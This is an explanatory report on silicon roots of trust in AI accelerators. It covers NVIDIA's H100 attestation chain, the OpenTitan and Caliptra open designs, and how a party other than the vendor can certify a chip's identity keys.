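# Open-source silicon roots of trust, ownership transfer and who can vouch for an AI accelerator

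## Why does an accelerator's identity depend on its vendor's signature?

A silicon root of trust is a small security circuit in a chip, together with the first code the chip runs, which nobody can change after manufacture. It holds a secret unique to that chip, checks the chip's firmware and signs statements about the chip's state. AI accelerators, the processors used to train and run large neural networks, contain such circuits because the people who depend on them often never see the machine. For example, a hospital that sends patient records to a rented graphics processor (GPU) wants to know that the GPU is genuine and in a protected mode. Governments may also have a use for this circuit. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which proposes hardware that would let AI developers prove how they use their computing power, starts with accelerators because frontier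 AI needs large numbers of them and their supply chain is highly concentrated.

Every such use needs someone to state that a particular key belongs to a genuine chip. Today the chip vendor, the company that designs and sells the accelerator, normally does this. Open-source designs for the security circuit, chiefly OpenTitan and Caliptra, might let a regulator, an inspector or the data-centre operator do it instead.

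### What the circuit does

The vendor's signature is first used in secure boot. Each stage of a chip's firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages it, runs only if an earlier stage has verified its signature. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how this works on NVIDIA's H100 from driver code, patents and a developer forum post by an NVIDIA engineer. Some boards carry a separate security controller, which checks the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor, a unit inside the GPU. That unit's own read-only boot code checks the firmware too. NVIDIA's driver then gives the Foundation Security Processor a small program for the processor that manages the GPU. If the small program's signature is valid, it runs and verifies the much larger program that manages the GPU.

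Secure boot blocks code that the vendor did not sign, but it does not show a remote party which of the vendor's many signed versions is running. To provide that information, the chip takes measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of each piece of firmware and its settings. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the input changes. In attestation, a remote verifier sends the chip an unpredictable number called a nonce, and the chip signs the nonce together with the hashes and sends them back. The nonce prevents an operator from passing off an old report as a current one.

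### Why a valid signature is not enough

A verifier can check the signature on a report with the signer's public key. A valid signature proves only that whoever signed the report held the matching private key. An operator with no accelerator could generate a key pair on a laptop, write a flawless report about an H100 that doesn't exist and sign it, and the signature would be valid.

A link between the key and a piece of hardware is still missing. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues call that link an endorsement in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334, which the Internet Engineering Task Force, or IETF, published in January 2023). An endorsement is a secure statement in which some party, the endorser, vouches for what the device can do, for example collect facts about itself, keep secrets and sign reports. Their example is a manufacturer's certificate for a public key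 whose private half exists only inside the device.

They also reserve the term "root of trust", in most cases, for components that need an endorsement because nothing generates evidence about them. Boot code, for example, measures the firmware above it, but nothing measures the boot code itself. The verifier has to rely on someone's endorsement of it or carry out a security analysis of that specific device.

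The architecture does not require the endorsement to come from the vendor. *Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) Endorsements* (Thaler, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026), a draft that refines RFC 9334, mentions a certification body alongside the manufacturer as a possible endorser. Whoever sets the verifier's policy decides which endorsers to accept, and for which parts of the device. The verifier cannot rely on the device's own report for this decision, because the device being checked would then determine who can vouch for it.

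### One chain, link by link

Many devices tie their keys to their firmware with DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, a scheme from the industry body Trusted Computing Group. The chip starts with a secret that only its first code can read. Before handing over control, that code hashes the next layer of firmware and combines the hash with the secret to derive a new secret and key pair for that layer. The new secret is s′ = KDF(s, H(next layer)), where s is the current secret, H is the hash and KDF is a key derivation function. Each layer repeats this step for the one above. Because KDF is one-way, firmware cannot recover the secret of the layer below. Each layer also signs a certificate for the key of the layer above, forming a chain of signatures that begins in the hardware. If anyone alters a layer, its key and every key above it change, so certificates for the old keys no longer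 match.

The H100 works roughly this way. Gu and colleagues extracted its five certificates by intercepting functions in NVIDIA's driver and attestation tools. The attestation report comes after the certificates.

| Link | Signing key | What the verifier learns |
|---|---|---|
| Root certificate | NVIDIA's root key, signing itself | Nothing new; the verifier has already decided to trust this key |
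| Model certificate | NVIDIA's root key | NVIDIA has set up a branch for this GPU model |
| Provisioner certificate | The model branch's key | This authority may issue identities to single chips |
| Device identity certificate | The provisioner's key | This public key belongs to one particular NVIDIA GPU |
| Attestation certificate | The device identity key, inside the GPU | A further key belongs to the same GPU, started with particular firmware |
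| Attestation report | The attestation key, inside the GPU | Hashes of the firmware and settings now in place |

NVIDIA's signing authorities issue the certificates down to the device identity certificate, and the chip signs everything below it. If NVIDIA, or someone with its keys, issues that certificate for a key held outside any GPU, the signatures below it can't show that they came from a real GPU, however good the hardware is.

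Besides following signatures, the verifier replaces the root certificate supplied by the driver with its own copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver. It also queries an online service to check whether NVIDIA has revoked any certificate in the chain; NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes that service as giving the status of device identity certificates in real time. Then it compares the report's 64 measurement records with reference values, which are lists of acceptable hashes that NVIDIA publishes and signs through a separate certificate chain. The verifier therefore relies on NVIDIA to establish whether the chip is genuine, whether its certificates are still valid, and which firmware measurements are acceptable.

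This dependence remains even when another company's service does the checking. Intel's verification service, Intel Trust Authority, can check NVIDIA GPUs with a locally installed verifier, but that verifier still fetches its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA.

### Who signs today, and what stays closed

NVIDIA runs its own public-key infrastructure for its devices, consisting of a root key and the certificates under it. The equipment around the accelerator follows the same pattern as the H100. According to NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View*, every identity key in the switch tray of a GB200 system, which links many GPUs into one machine, has a certificate chain that ends in an NVIDIA authority. For one of the tray's security chips, NVIDIA describes signing authorities at each manufacturing facility, which certify devices under its root. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation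 and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, a guide to its networking products, uses the IETF's terms and names NVIDIA as both endorser and provider of reference values.

NVIDIA (2026) states that it does not support attestation certificates from anyone else on the external roots of trust, which are separate security controllers, so customers cannot add their own. On its ConnectX-9 network card, however, NVIDIA's certificate chain occupies the first slot and customers can install their own chains in the others. This suggests that the restriction on the controllers is more a product decision than a technical limit.

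The evidence for AMD is thinner. An IETF wiki page describes the service AMD uses to distribute certificates for its server processors. Each certificate is specific to one physical CPU and its firmware version, and chains through the product family to AMD's root. AMD's own specification describes the same chain. Neither document covers Instinct, AMD's line of AI accelerators. AMD's *SPDM Attestation* covers an accelerator card for video, the Alveo MA35D. It explains how the card reports its measurements and how a signed file describes the expected values, which is a separate matter from who signs for the card's identity. AMD probably signs for Instinct as it does for its CPUs, but these documents do not establish it.

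Most of NVIDIA's root of trust is closed. The company has published the source code of its kernel driver modules and attestation tools, but the GPU's firmware and the design of its security processors remain secret. Gu and colleagues could not determine which processor produces the attestation report. According to a talk at an NVIDIA conference, it is the Foundation Security Processor, but according to NVIDIA's patents, it is the Secure Processor. They point out that the difference does not matter to a user who trusts the whole GPU, since both processors are inside the trusted boundary. It would matter to an inspector who wanted to know where the key is and what can access it.

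### Taking the vendor's word

There is a decent case for trusting the vendor's signature. The vendor designed the chip and arranged for its manufacture, so it is better placed than anyone to know which keys went into which devices. Its paying customers rely on the same root key as a regulator would, and they would have reason to leave a vendor they caught signing for fake chips. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) puts the argument in terms of collusion. A cloud company that wants to cheat its customer needs the hardware manufacturer's help, so a customer who thinks such a conspiracy unlikely has strong grounds for confidence. The paper's pilot relied on this argument. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model, answered private safety-test prompts inside a protected H100 environment, so that Google could not read the prompts and the evaluators could not read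 the model's weights. Google also owned the cloud, so the evaluators' protection against Google depended on the chipmakers.

Trask and colleagues also point out that every user of AMD and Intel CPUs gets the same closed firmware, so an operator cannot prepare a special version for one victim. This protection does not apply to certificates, because a vendor issues them one chip at a time. A single false certificate, for a key held in software, would not change any other customer's chips.

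The collusion argument also weakens when the vendor is a party to the dispute. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) says that attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it", because the verifier must now trust the vendor's endorsements and the supply chain and key management behind them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that, for international agreements on AI, there may be no entity that all sides would trust with deep visibility into their AI programmes, and it proposes open-source hardware in response. The same concern applies to signing an accelerator's identity, because a government that suspects an American vendor of acting for Washington will learn little from that vendor's certificate.

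On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an accelerator designed for the Chinese market under American export controls, and to submit supporting documents. NVIDIA denied that its chips contain backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. Attestation could not have helped either side, because firmware with a backdoor added by NVIDIA would still carry NVIDIA's signature. At best, attestation would have shown that the chips were NVIDIA's and ran NVIDIA's firmware, which nobody disputed.

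Outsiders also can't establish much about a closed design by probing it. Gu and colleagues read the whole 16-megabyte window of control registers that an H100 exposes to its host computer, which took about 4.2 million reads. With the GPU in its protected mode, 1,042 locations still returned non-zero values. NVIDIA has published no register specification that would explain them all, and Gu and colleagues called on the company to say what these locations do and why they need to stay exposed. These results are not evidence of a backdoor in the H100 or the H20.

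### Three meanings of independence

"Vendor-independent endorsement" can mean that someone other than the vendor inspects the design. The inspector reads the source code of the circuit and its firmware and judges whether the secret can leak or a hidden path exists. The Chinese regulator's question required this kind of answer. Such an inspection does not show whether any given chip follows the design.

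A draft specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre hardware designs, describes how a data-centre operator might issue a certificate for a chip under its own root key when the device arrives. The operator's verifiers then check the device's reports against that root, and a later theft of the vendor's keys does not undermine devices already enrolled. But according to the draft, whose contributors come from AMD, NVIDIA, Google and Broadcom, issuing the certificate "necessarily involves" trusting the vendor's infrastructure at that moment. The operator may have other signals that a device is authentic, but it starts from the vendor's certificate.

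It can also mean knowing, without relying on the vendor's word, which key is in which chip. This is the hardest to get. Birkholz and colleagues observe that when a chip generates its own key pair, the public key doesn't have to be secret, but someone must guard its chain of custody from the chip to the endorser. Otherwise, an attacker can get the endorser to vouch for a key the attacker controls. A regulator could read every line of an open design and keep its own root key in a vault, but if its only evidence that a key came from a chip were the vendor's list, it could still endorse a key held in a software emulator.

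## What do OpenTitan and Caliptra publish, and which chips contain them?

A regulator can inspect the circuit behind an accelerator's signature only if the circuit's design is published and the accelerator contains it. OpenTitan already ships as a small security chip in Chromebooks. Caliptra is a block designed to go inside large data-centre chips, and AMD, Google and Microsoft have committed to using it in some of theirs. But AMD and Microsoft name neither design when they describe their newest accelerators. The public evidence for the other two companies shows only that Google has committed to using Caliptra and that NVIDIA is a member of the project.

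### Two designs side by side

Google started OpenTitan and has built it with outside partners over seven years. The project's first complete design, Earl Grey, is a chip in its own package with its own processor and memory. It sits on a circuit board next to the main processor. Caliptra is built into another chip instead of having its own package. An integrator, the company that assembles the complete chip, adds Caliptra's RTL (the circuit's source code) to its own, and the fab makes both as one piece of silicon.

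| | OpenTitan (Earl Grey) | Caliptra |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Complete, separate security chip | Block inside a larger chip |
| Origin | Google and partners; public since 2019 | AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, at the Open Compute Project; public since 2022 |
| Home of the code | lowRISC, a non-profit company | CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation project |
| Licence | Apache | Apache 2.0 |
| Main parts | Ibex processor, cryptographic engines, key manager, random-number generator, flash memory | VeeR processor, cryptographic engines, key vault; from version 2, an optional second processor with fuse and recovery controllers |
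| Public material | RTL, boot code, firmware, tests, documentation | RTL, boot code, firmware, tests, documentation |

The Apache licence lets anyone use, change and manufacture the designs. It also lets a company keep its changes secret, so a chip can contain a modified Caliptra that nobody outside the company has read.

Both projects publish their tests as well as their circuits, so an inspector can see what the designers checked and what they left out. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) reports more than 40,000 tests a night and coverage above 90%, both for the individual blocks and for Earl Grey as a whole. Coverage means the share of the code, and of a list of planned situations, that the tests exercise in simulation. High coverage does not rule out bugs, and simulating the RTL cannot reveal faults introduced during manufacture.

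Caliptra likewise publishes the code, test benches, coverage reports and validation results for every release, according to Bryankel (2025) in *Caliptra 2.1*, a post on Microsoft's Azure blog. Outside firms also carry out formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a circuit has a stated property in every possible state, not only those a test reaches.

The two projects share some circuits. Google says engineers are adapting OpenTitan parts for Caliptra, and lowRISC's *OpenTitan Ships in Chromebooks* describes that reuse as already under way. lowRISC is also working with Google and Microsoft on the tests for Caliptra 2.2, according to CHIPS Alliance (2026). An inspector who has studied one design therefore already knows part of the other, though a flaw in a shared circuit could affect both.

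Anyone can attend Caliptra's meetings, and anyone who signs a contributor agreement can submit code. But a technical committee of the four founding companies makes the major technical decisions, according to the slides in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*. The committee decides by a three-quarters vote, so if each company has one vote, three of them must agree. It also sets the project's governance and decides who may use the Caliptra name.

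All four companies design AI accelerators. A regulator could propose that Caliptra accept the regulator's key at manufacture, but it would need the consent of companies whose chips it hoped to inspect. It could also make its own version from the public code, but it would then have to persuade a chip vendor to build that version into its chips.

### Recording the boot or controlling it

Caliptra can either record what an accelerator boots or decide what it boots. This depends on which of two modes the integrator chooses.

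Version 1 offered only passive mode. The Caliptra specification, which CHIPS Alliance (2024) extended to version 2.0 in July 2025, describes how a chip boots in this mode. At power-on, two pieces of unchangeable boot code start: Caliptra's, which is public, and the chip vendor's, which normally isn't. The vendor's code waits for Caliptra to signal that it is ready, then fetches the first piece of firmware. If this is Caliptra's own firmware, the vendor's code passes it to Caliptra, which checks its signature, measures it and runs it. If it is other firmware, the vendor's code hashes it, deposits the hash with Caliptra and runs the firmware. Each piece of firmware then does the same for the next one. Once Caliptra's firmware is running, it can sign a report of all the deposited hashes.

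Apart from its own firmware, Caliptra receives only hashes in this mode. If the vendor's boot code gives Caliptra the hash of an approved program and then runs a different one, Caliptra will sign the false hash with a genuine key, and a remote verifier will find nothing wrong with the report. An inspector who had read all of Caliptra's code would still need to read the vendor's boot code to rule this out.

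The specification does guard against one way of leaving firmware out of the report. Caliptra's boot code can hold at most eight measurements before its main firmware starts. If the vendor's code needs to record more than eight, the chip must disable attestation until the next full restart, so it cannot sign an incomplete list.

Version 2 added subsystem mode, in which Caliptra becomes the root of trust for the whole chip. The integrator includes a second small processor, the Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU), to run firmware specific to that chip. The boot then goes as follows:

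1. A management controller on the server board sends Caliptra's firmware into the chip, and Caliptra's boot code checks, measures and starts it.
2. The controller sends a manifest for the rest of the chip's firmware. Caliptra checks its signature and measures it.
3. The controller sends the MCU's main firmware. Caliptra places it in the MCU's memory, authorises it and allows the MCU to run it.
4. The MCU fetches the remaining firmware and uses Caliptra to authorise each piece.

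In this arrangement, Caliptra's public code handles the MCU's firmware directly instead of accepting a hash from closed code, and it can block that firmware from starting. An inspector can therefore learn much more about the accelerator's boot by reading Caliptra's code.

Some of the code may still be closed. The MCU has its own unchangeable boot code, which starts at the same time as Caliptra's. This code may set the chip's clocks or apply patches stored in fuses before Caliptra's firmware is running, and the specification relies on it to report those steps. CHIPS Alliance publishes a reference version of the MCU's boot code, but integrators can adapt the MCU's software to their own chips. The firmware that Caliptra authorises may also be secret, and a valid signature does not show what the firmware does.

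The integrator fixes the mode when it builds the chip, through a setting that CHIPS Alliance documents in its integration specification. So an inspector needs to know the Caliptra version and mode, not just that an accelerator "uses Caliptra", to determine how much of the boot Caliptra controls.

Caliptra's size is unlikely to be the main reason to prefer passive mode. The specification lists its area as about a quarter of a square millimetre in a modern manufacturing process, while a large accelerator die covers several hundred square millimetres. At 400 MHz, Caliptra boots and generates its chain of identity certificates in under 200 milliseconds.

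Kelly (2025), in *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*, counts 1,640,145 logic gates in the complete subsystem. The largest block, with 521,368 gates, is Adams Bridge, an accelerator for cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers. The MCU and its controllers have roughly 280,000 gates, about a sixth of the total. A vendor that stays with passive mode is more likely doing so to keep its existing root of trust and add Caliptra beside it than to save those gates.

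### What has no public source

RTL describes what a circuit does, and engineers have to turn it into a physical layout before a fab can manufacture the chip. Most of the components they use for this come from the fab or specialist suppliers under confidentiality agreements. The Caliptra specification excludes this work. It lists "Foundry IP integration", "Physical design countermeasures" and "Analog IPs" as "explicitly out of scope", along with testing and initialisation after manufacture, and certification.

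In practice, an inspector who has the public code for Caliptra still lacks the source for several parts of the finished chip:

- **Cell libraries.** These are the fab's ready-made layouts for basic logic gates. Every line of the RTL ends up as some arrangement of them.
- **Memories.** Caliptra's boot code is public, but the read-only memory that stores it comes from a supplier. So does the working memory, of which Kelly counts 585 kilobytes.
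- **Fuses.** A chip keeps permanent data in fuses, including the value from which Caliptra derives its identity secret.
- **Analogue circuits.** These include the physical noise source that supplies Caliptra's random numbers.

CHIPS Alliance's slides show the memories, fuses and noise source as a "wrapper" around Caliptra's own hardware, so some of the parts that matter most for identity are in the wrapper. If a noise source produced predictable output and the factory used it to create a chip's secret, someone who knew the pattern could work out the secret, and nobody could find the flaw by reading the published RTL.

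Earl Grey has the same gap, although it is a complete chip. Its public code uses generic models of the flash memory, fuses and analogue circuits, and the manufacturer has to supply the real ones. A government that wanted its own Earl Grey would therefore still need a fab's confidential components. Google presents OpenTitan as a design that buyers can either purchase or manufacture for themselves, which is true of the logic but not of these components.

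Caliptra's reference code is intended for integrators to adopt "as-is, without modification", which would let one inspection of the code cover many chips. But an integrator still chooses the wrapper, so two chips with identical Caliptra code can differ in how well they protect the same secret.

### Where OpenTitan has shipped

Nuvoton, a Taiwanese chip company, makes the OpenTitan chip. Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025) announced the start of manufacture in February 2025, and in March 2026 Google announced that the chip was shipping in Chromebooks. TechRadar's *Chromebooks and data centers today, Pixel and more tomorrow* identifies the first models as the Dell Chromebook 11 CC11260 and its 2-in-1 version. Fraunhofer AISEC, a German security institute, is testing the chip with Google and lowRISC, and its *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* confirms that the chip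 implements Earl Grey.

In March 2026 Google said it was also preparing to use OpenTitan in its data centres and expected to deploy the chip later that year. The announcement doesn't establish that any server now contains the chip. Even after deployment, Earl Grey would be a separate chip on the board and would not hold an accelerator's own identity key. A later section discusses how far such a chip could still vouch for a closed accelerator.

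OpenTitan also has a design called Darjeeling, which, like Caliptra, is meant to go inside larger chips. According to OpenTitan's project timeline, the start-up Rivos announced "the successful secure provisioning" of a root of trust based on Darjeeling in October 2025. Provisioning means writing secrets, keys and settings into a chip, so Rivos must have had working silicon. Rivos has worked on server processors and AI accelerators, which makes this the best lead to an accelerator with an OpenTitan root of trust. But the timeline entry does not identify the larger chip or mention a product on sale.

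### Who has promised Caliptra, and who has shipped it

The clearest promise is in the specification, which calls Caliptra "a committed intercept for Google and Microsoft first party Cloud silicon". An "intercept" is a planned place in a coming generation of products, and first-party silicon means the chips these companies design for themselves. The specification makes the same commitment for AMD's server chips. Expectations were even higher after Caliptra's launch in 2022, when SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* reported, from conversations with engineers, that Microsoft and Google seemed certain to require a Caliptra-based root of trust in the chips their suppliers sold them. That requirement would have applied to almost every accelerator vendor.

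Despite its commitment, AMD has not yet publicly linked an accelerator to Caliptra. AMD launched the Instinct MI400 series in 2026. Its white paper on the MI455X, the model aimed at frontier AI, lists a "silicon root of trust" that supports SPDM, a standard protocol that lets a device report its identity and measurements. Caliptra can sign such reports, but so can many proprietary designs. The launch statement from AMD (2026) mentions secure boot and hardware-based protections, but neither document names Caliptra.

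The commitment applies more clearly to Venice, AMD's new server processor. StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice* describes Venice's "enhanced root of trust", which uses 4,096-bit RSA signatures and post-quantum algorithms. Kelly's list of Caliptra's hardware includes an engine for elliptic-curve signatures but none for RSA. This suggests that at least part of Venice's root of trust is AMD's own design, though Caliptra could be present alongside it in passive mode.

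Microsoft is Caliptra's most vocal supporter. Bryankel writes of "broad adoption" since version 1.0 but names no product. Microsoft's *Protecting Azure Infrastructure from silicon to systems* also promotes Caliptra without identifying a chip that contains it. Microsoft says it put its own security chip, the Azure Integrated HSM, in every new Azure server in 2025. That chip stores customers' cryptographic keys, but the claim appears in the same presentation as Caliptra and is easy to mistake for evidence that Caliptra has been deployed.

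Microsoft's own accelerator, the Maia 200, would be the natural place to look for Caliptra. *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture* (Dighe and Levin, 2026) covers the chip's processors, memory, network and software at length but does not mention a root of trust. A chip of this sort almost certainly has one, so the omission is weak evidence about whether it uses Caliptra.

For Google, the commitment to first-party silicon would naturally include its AI accelerators, called TPUs, and CHIPS Alliance lists TPUs among the chips Caliptra is intended for. In its March 2026 announcement, however, Google describes Caliptra as a block that "can be integrated" into data-centre chips and does not say which of its own chips include it.

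NVIDIA has a seat on the committee that governs Caliptra, and its engineers are due to speak in Caliptra-related sessions at the Open Compute Project's summit in October 2026. But NVIDIA is not on the specification's list of adoption commitments. Gu and colleagues found that the H100 relies on NVIDIA's own closed security processors. This evidence doesn't establish what NVIDIA's later GPUs contain, but an inspector has no public commitment to start from.

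Axiado, a smaller company, makes the most specific product claim. It offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option in its TCU family of chips, which manage and protect a server. According to Axiado, Caliptra measures the firmware of the TCU's other security block before that block runs it. The TCU does not train or run large AI models, and its Caliptra can only be in passive mode because it is version 1.0.

### What the Caliptra name guarantees

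The licence allows a company to use Caliptra without saying so, which is one reason to be careful about inferring from a company's silence that its chips don't contain it. A company that wants to advertise Caliptra must meet further conditions, because the right to copy the code does not include the right to use the name.

The main condition is that a manufacturer must pass a trademark audit before it can claim that a product uses Caliptra, according to *Caliptra Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness*, an announcement from Keysight, which sells testing services. Many manufacturers combine this audit with a review under OCP SAFE, a programme in which approved outside firms examine the security of data-centre products.

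Part of the audit covers the identity certificates that attestation depends on. Thales, which sells equipment for protecting signing keys, cites a requirement from the project's checklist that the certificates for a chip's initial identity, and those of the authorities that issue them, must follow specified formats and cryptographic standards. This ensures that any verifier can read the certificates and that their keys are strong enough, but it doesn't specify who should sign them.

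The index in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Documentation* lists a trademark usage policy, a description of the audit process and brand guidelines, so an outsider can find out the rules for using the Caliptra name. Checking whether a particular chip follows them is much harder, because an auditor would need to see how the integrator connected Caliptra to the rest of the chip, and that part of the design is normally secret. It is also unclear whether anyone has to publish audit results. If the results stay private, a buyer has to trust the auditor and the committee that licenses the name, which may be licensing it to its own members.

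OpenTitan has a similar policy. Anyone may use its name for the unmodified designs and source code, and for chips that have been certified and approved. A regulator who sees either project's name on a chip can infer that the vendor claims to have used the public design and that someone has reviewed the claim. A regulator that wanted more could make the full audit report a condition of signing for the chip.

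## How can someone other than the vendor sign for a chip's identity?

A chip with Caliptra derives several key pairs from its secret each time it starts, and the vendor normally certifies only the first. Another party can certify that key or a later one under its own root key, so its verifiers no longer need the vendor's certificate. The Open Compute Project and CHIPS Alliance have specified most of the steps. Enrolment is the weak point because the new party must decide whether the key belongs to a genuine chip before signing, and most of its evidence comes from the vendor.

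### From one secret to four keys

All the keys derive from the unique device secret (UDS), a 512-bit value stored in scrambled form in the chip's fuses. Caliptra's hardware unscrambles it at each cold start. CHIPS Alliance describes the derivation in its boot code specification for version 2.1. Each step puts a secret, a fixed text label and sometimes other data through HMAC, a keyed hash function that is impractical to reverse. The key derivation function (KDF) in the table is built from HMAC.

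| Key | Secret behind the key | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| IDevID (initial device identity) | C₁ = KDF(UDS, "idevid_cdi") | A different UDS |
| LDevID (local device identity) | C₂ = HMAC(HMAC(C₁, "ldevid_cdi"), field entropy) | New field entropy |
| FMC alias key | C₃ = KDF(C₂, "alias_fmc_cdi", M) | A different first firmware stage, or a change in the conditions under which it starts |
| RT alias key | C₄, which mixes C₃ with a hash of the runtime firmware | Different runtime firmware |

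FMC stands for "first mutable code", the first firmware that can be updated. M is a hash of that firmware and its starting conditions. These include the chip's lifecycle stage, whether debugging is on, the firmware's security version number, and the public keys of the vendor and the device owner, who both sign Caliptra's firmware.

A change in one row also changes every key below it, but none above. For example, a higher security version number changes both alias keys, even if the FMC code is identical, but leaves the IDevID and LDevID unchanged.

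Each secret yields two key pairs, one for elliptic-curve signatures and one for ML-DSA, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. For example, the seed for the IDevID's elliptic-curve pair is KDF(C₁, "idevid_ecc_key"). Both pairs go through the same steps, so it is simpler to treat them as one key.

The vendor signs the IDevID's certificate, the IDevID signs the LDevID's, the LDevID signs the FMC alias key's, and the FMC alias key signs the RT alias key's. The boot code erases the IDevID and LDevID private keys as soon as each has signed the next certificate, so updatable firmware never has access to either key. A bug in that firmware therefore can't leak them, but the firmware also can't use them to sign a certificate request.

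The LDevID exists because nobody can renew the IDevID. According to the Caliptra specification from CHIPS Alliance, the IDevID's certificate is valid until December 31, 9999. If someone copies the UDS at the factory, they can impersonate the chip for the rest of its life. To guard against this, the buyer has the chip burn up to 256 random bits, called field entropy, into its fuses after delivery. On the next restart, the chip has an LDevID that the thief cannot calculate from the UDS alone. The IDevID stays the same, so the vendor's certificate still matches it.

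### Another root key for the same chip

In the Open Compute Project's terminology, a public-key infrastructure (PKI) owner is a party that certifies chips under its own root key. The project's draft specification on device identity provisioning lets each PKI owner choose which of a chip's keys to certify.

The choice of which key to certify matters because each key depends on different inputs. A certificate for the IDevID keeps matching the chip as long as the UDS is intact, but it offers no protection if someone has stolen the UDS. A certificate for the LDevID still matches after firmware updates, and it protects against a theft of the UDS before delivery if the buyer has burned field entropy. A certificate for the FMC alias key ties the chip to particular firmware and a particular device owner, so it must be replaced whenever either changes.

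In the draft's example, a tenant leases a machine from a data-centre operator and certifies a key that depends on the operator's configuration and the FMC. If the operator changes either one, the chip derives a different key, which no longer matches the tenant's certificate. The tenant can therefore notice the change without inspecting a list of hashes.

The draft calls this deactivation, and the operator can reverse it by restoring the old firmware, which brings back the old key and makes the certificate work again. That is a problem if the tenant has since learned of a security flaw in that firmware. Caliptra can refuse firmware below a minimum version set in its fuses, but a tenant who wants to withdraw a certificate permanently needs a revocation list, and the draft leaves revocation out of scope.

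Several PKI owners can certify the same chip at once. The chip keeps their certificates in separate numbered slots, and a verifier specifies a slot when it requests a report. CHIPS Alliance's *In-field Provisioning and Management of SPDM Certificate Slots* assigns slot 0 to the vendor, slot 2 to the owner and slot 3 to a tenant, and leaves slot 1 free. Nobody can rewrite slot 0 in the field. The slots on NVIDIA's ConnectX-9 network card follow a similar pattern.

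A PKI owner does not need a slot. The draft allows it to give its certificate directly to the verifiers, although storing the certificate in the chip is usually easier. An outside endorser could therefore publish its certificates on its own server.

The draft is unfinished, and in January 2026 it still had placeholders where it should explain how to discover a chip's keys, the full details of installing a certificate, how to request a particular certificate, and what changes under confidential computing. Fabrizio Damato of AMD, one of its contributors, has been trying to fill them. His first proposal on installation, Damato (2025), *Expanding "Issuing and provisioning an identity certificate" in Device Identity Provisioning Specification*, dates from September 2025 and gave slots 1 to 7 to other PKI owners. It closed without entering the draft. A second proposal, fdamato (2025), under his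 GitHub name, covers a command that returns each slot's owner. It was still open in March 2026, though CHIPS Alliance's slot documentation already uses the command.

The newest proposal, Damato (2026), in *device-identity-provisioning*, covers how a requester finds out which keys a chip has. The requester asks for key number 0, which cannot be a real key, and the chip returns a signed list of its keys and the inputs used to derive each one. In June 2026 the proposal was still open, and reviewers were correcting basic points, such as an example that described the IDevID as derived from the first mutable code, when it comes from the UDS. A company that builds to the draft now may have to change its firmware later.

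### Closing the gap in the certificate request

To get a certificate, a device normally sends a certificate signing request (CSR), a message that contains its public key and a signature made with the matching private key. SPDM, the attestation protocol, includes a command for this.

An ordinary CSR proves that the sender holds the private key, but not that the sender is a chip. A PKI owner that relied on it alone could certify a key pair made on a laptop.

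In the Open Compute Project's draft, a second, outer signature covers the CSR. The requester sends a random 32-byte nonce and names the key it wants to certify. The chip puts the CSR, the nonce and a list of the inputs used to derive that key into a token. It signs the token with its attestation key, whose certificates lead to a party the requester already trusts. The laptop cannot produce the outer signature because it has no such attestation key. The draft calls the result an "envelope-signed CSR". Damato's 2026 proposal renames it "attested CSR" and makes the outer signature compulsory.

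The draft allows the inner signature field of a CSR to contain only zeros, and gives the LDevID as an example of a key that may need this. On Caliptra, this is probably because the boot code has already erased the LDevID private key by the time the firmware assembles the request. The requester can still check that the public key in the CSR matches the one in the LDevID certificate, which the boot code signed with the IDevID and which is part of the certificate chain behind the envelope.

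The requester also chooses which certificate chain backs the envelope, either the one in the vendor's slot or one in a slot that another PKI owner has filled. A tenant could therefore accept a chip because the operator had already certified it, without checking the vendor's certificate.

The IETF's *Remote Attestation with CSRs* (2025) defines fields that carry attestation evidence inside a certificate signing request (CSR), so that an ordinary certificate authority can receive the request and the evidence in one message.

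Chips already in production may not support any of this. The Caliptra 2.0 specification of July 2025 states that Caliptra generates no CSR for the LDevID or either alias key, and that owners who want to certify them must use "proprietary flows". By June 2026, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Common Commands* included an optional command that exports an attested CSR for all three. Unlike the SPDM version, its request has no nonce field, so the requester cannot tell a fresh response from a recorded one using the command alone. A buyer who plans to run its own PKI should confirm before purchase which of these commands the chip's firmware supports.

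### One enrolment, step by step

Suppose an operator receives an accelerator with Caliptra 2.1 in subsystem mode, and the vendor has already certified its IDevID. The operator wants its own certificate on the LDevID. Putting CHIPS Alliance's instructions for field entropy together with its slot documentation gives this sequence:

1. In its own facility, the operator requests an attestation report through the vendor's slot and checks the certificates up to the vendor's root key.
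2. The operator tells the chip to burn field entropy. The chip sends a one-time 32-byte challenge, and the operator answers with an HMAC that covers the command, the fuse slot and the challenge. It repeats this for each slot it wants to burn.
3. The operator restarts the chip. The boot code derives a new LDevID and signs a certificate for it with the IDevID.
4. The operator asks about key pair 1, the LDevID. The chip answers with a slot mask of 0x00, which means that no slot yet has a certificate for it. The chip also reports that the owner's slot is number 2.
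5. The operator requests an envelope-signed CSR for key pair 1 and includes a new nonce. Caliptra's runtime firmware builds the CSR and signs the envelope with the RT alias key.
6. The operator checks the envelope, the nonce and the match with the LDevID certificate. Its certificate authority then signs a new certificate for the LDevID.
7. The operator writes its certificate chain into slot 2.
8. The operator asks about key pair 1 again. The mask is now 0x04, or 100 in binary, in which the third bit from the right stands for slot 2. It reads the chain back and requests a report through the new slot.

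From then on, the operator's verifiers need only the operator's root key to authenticate the chip.

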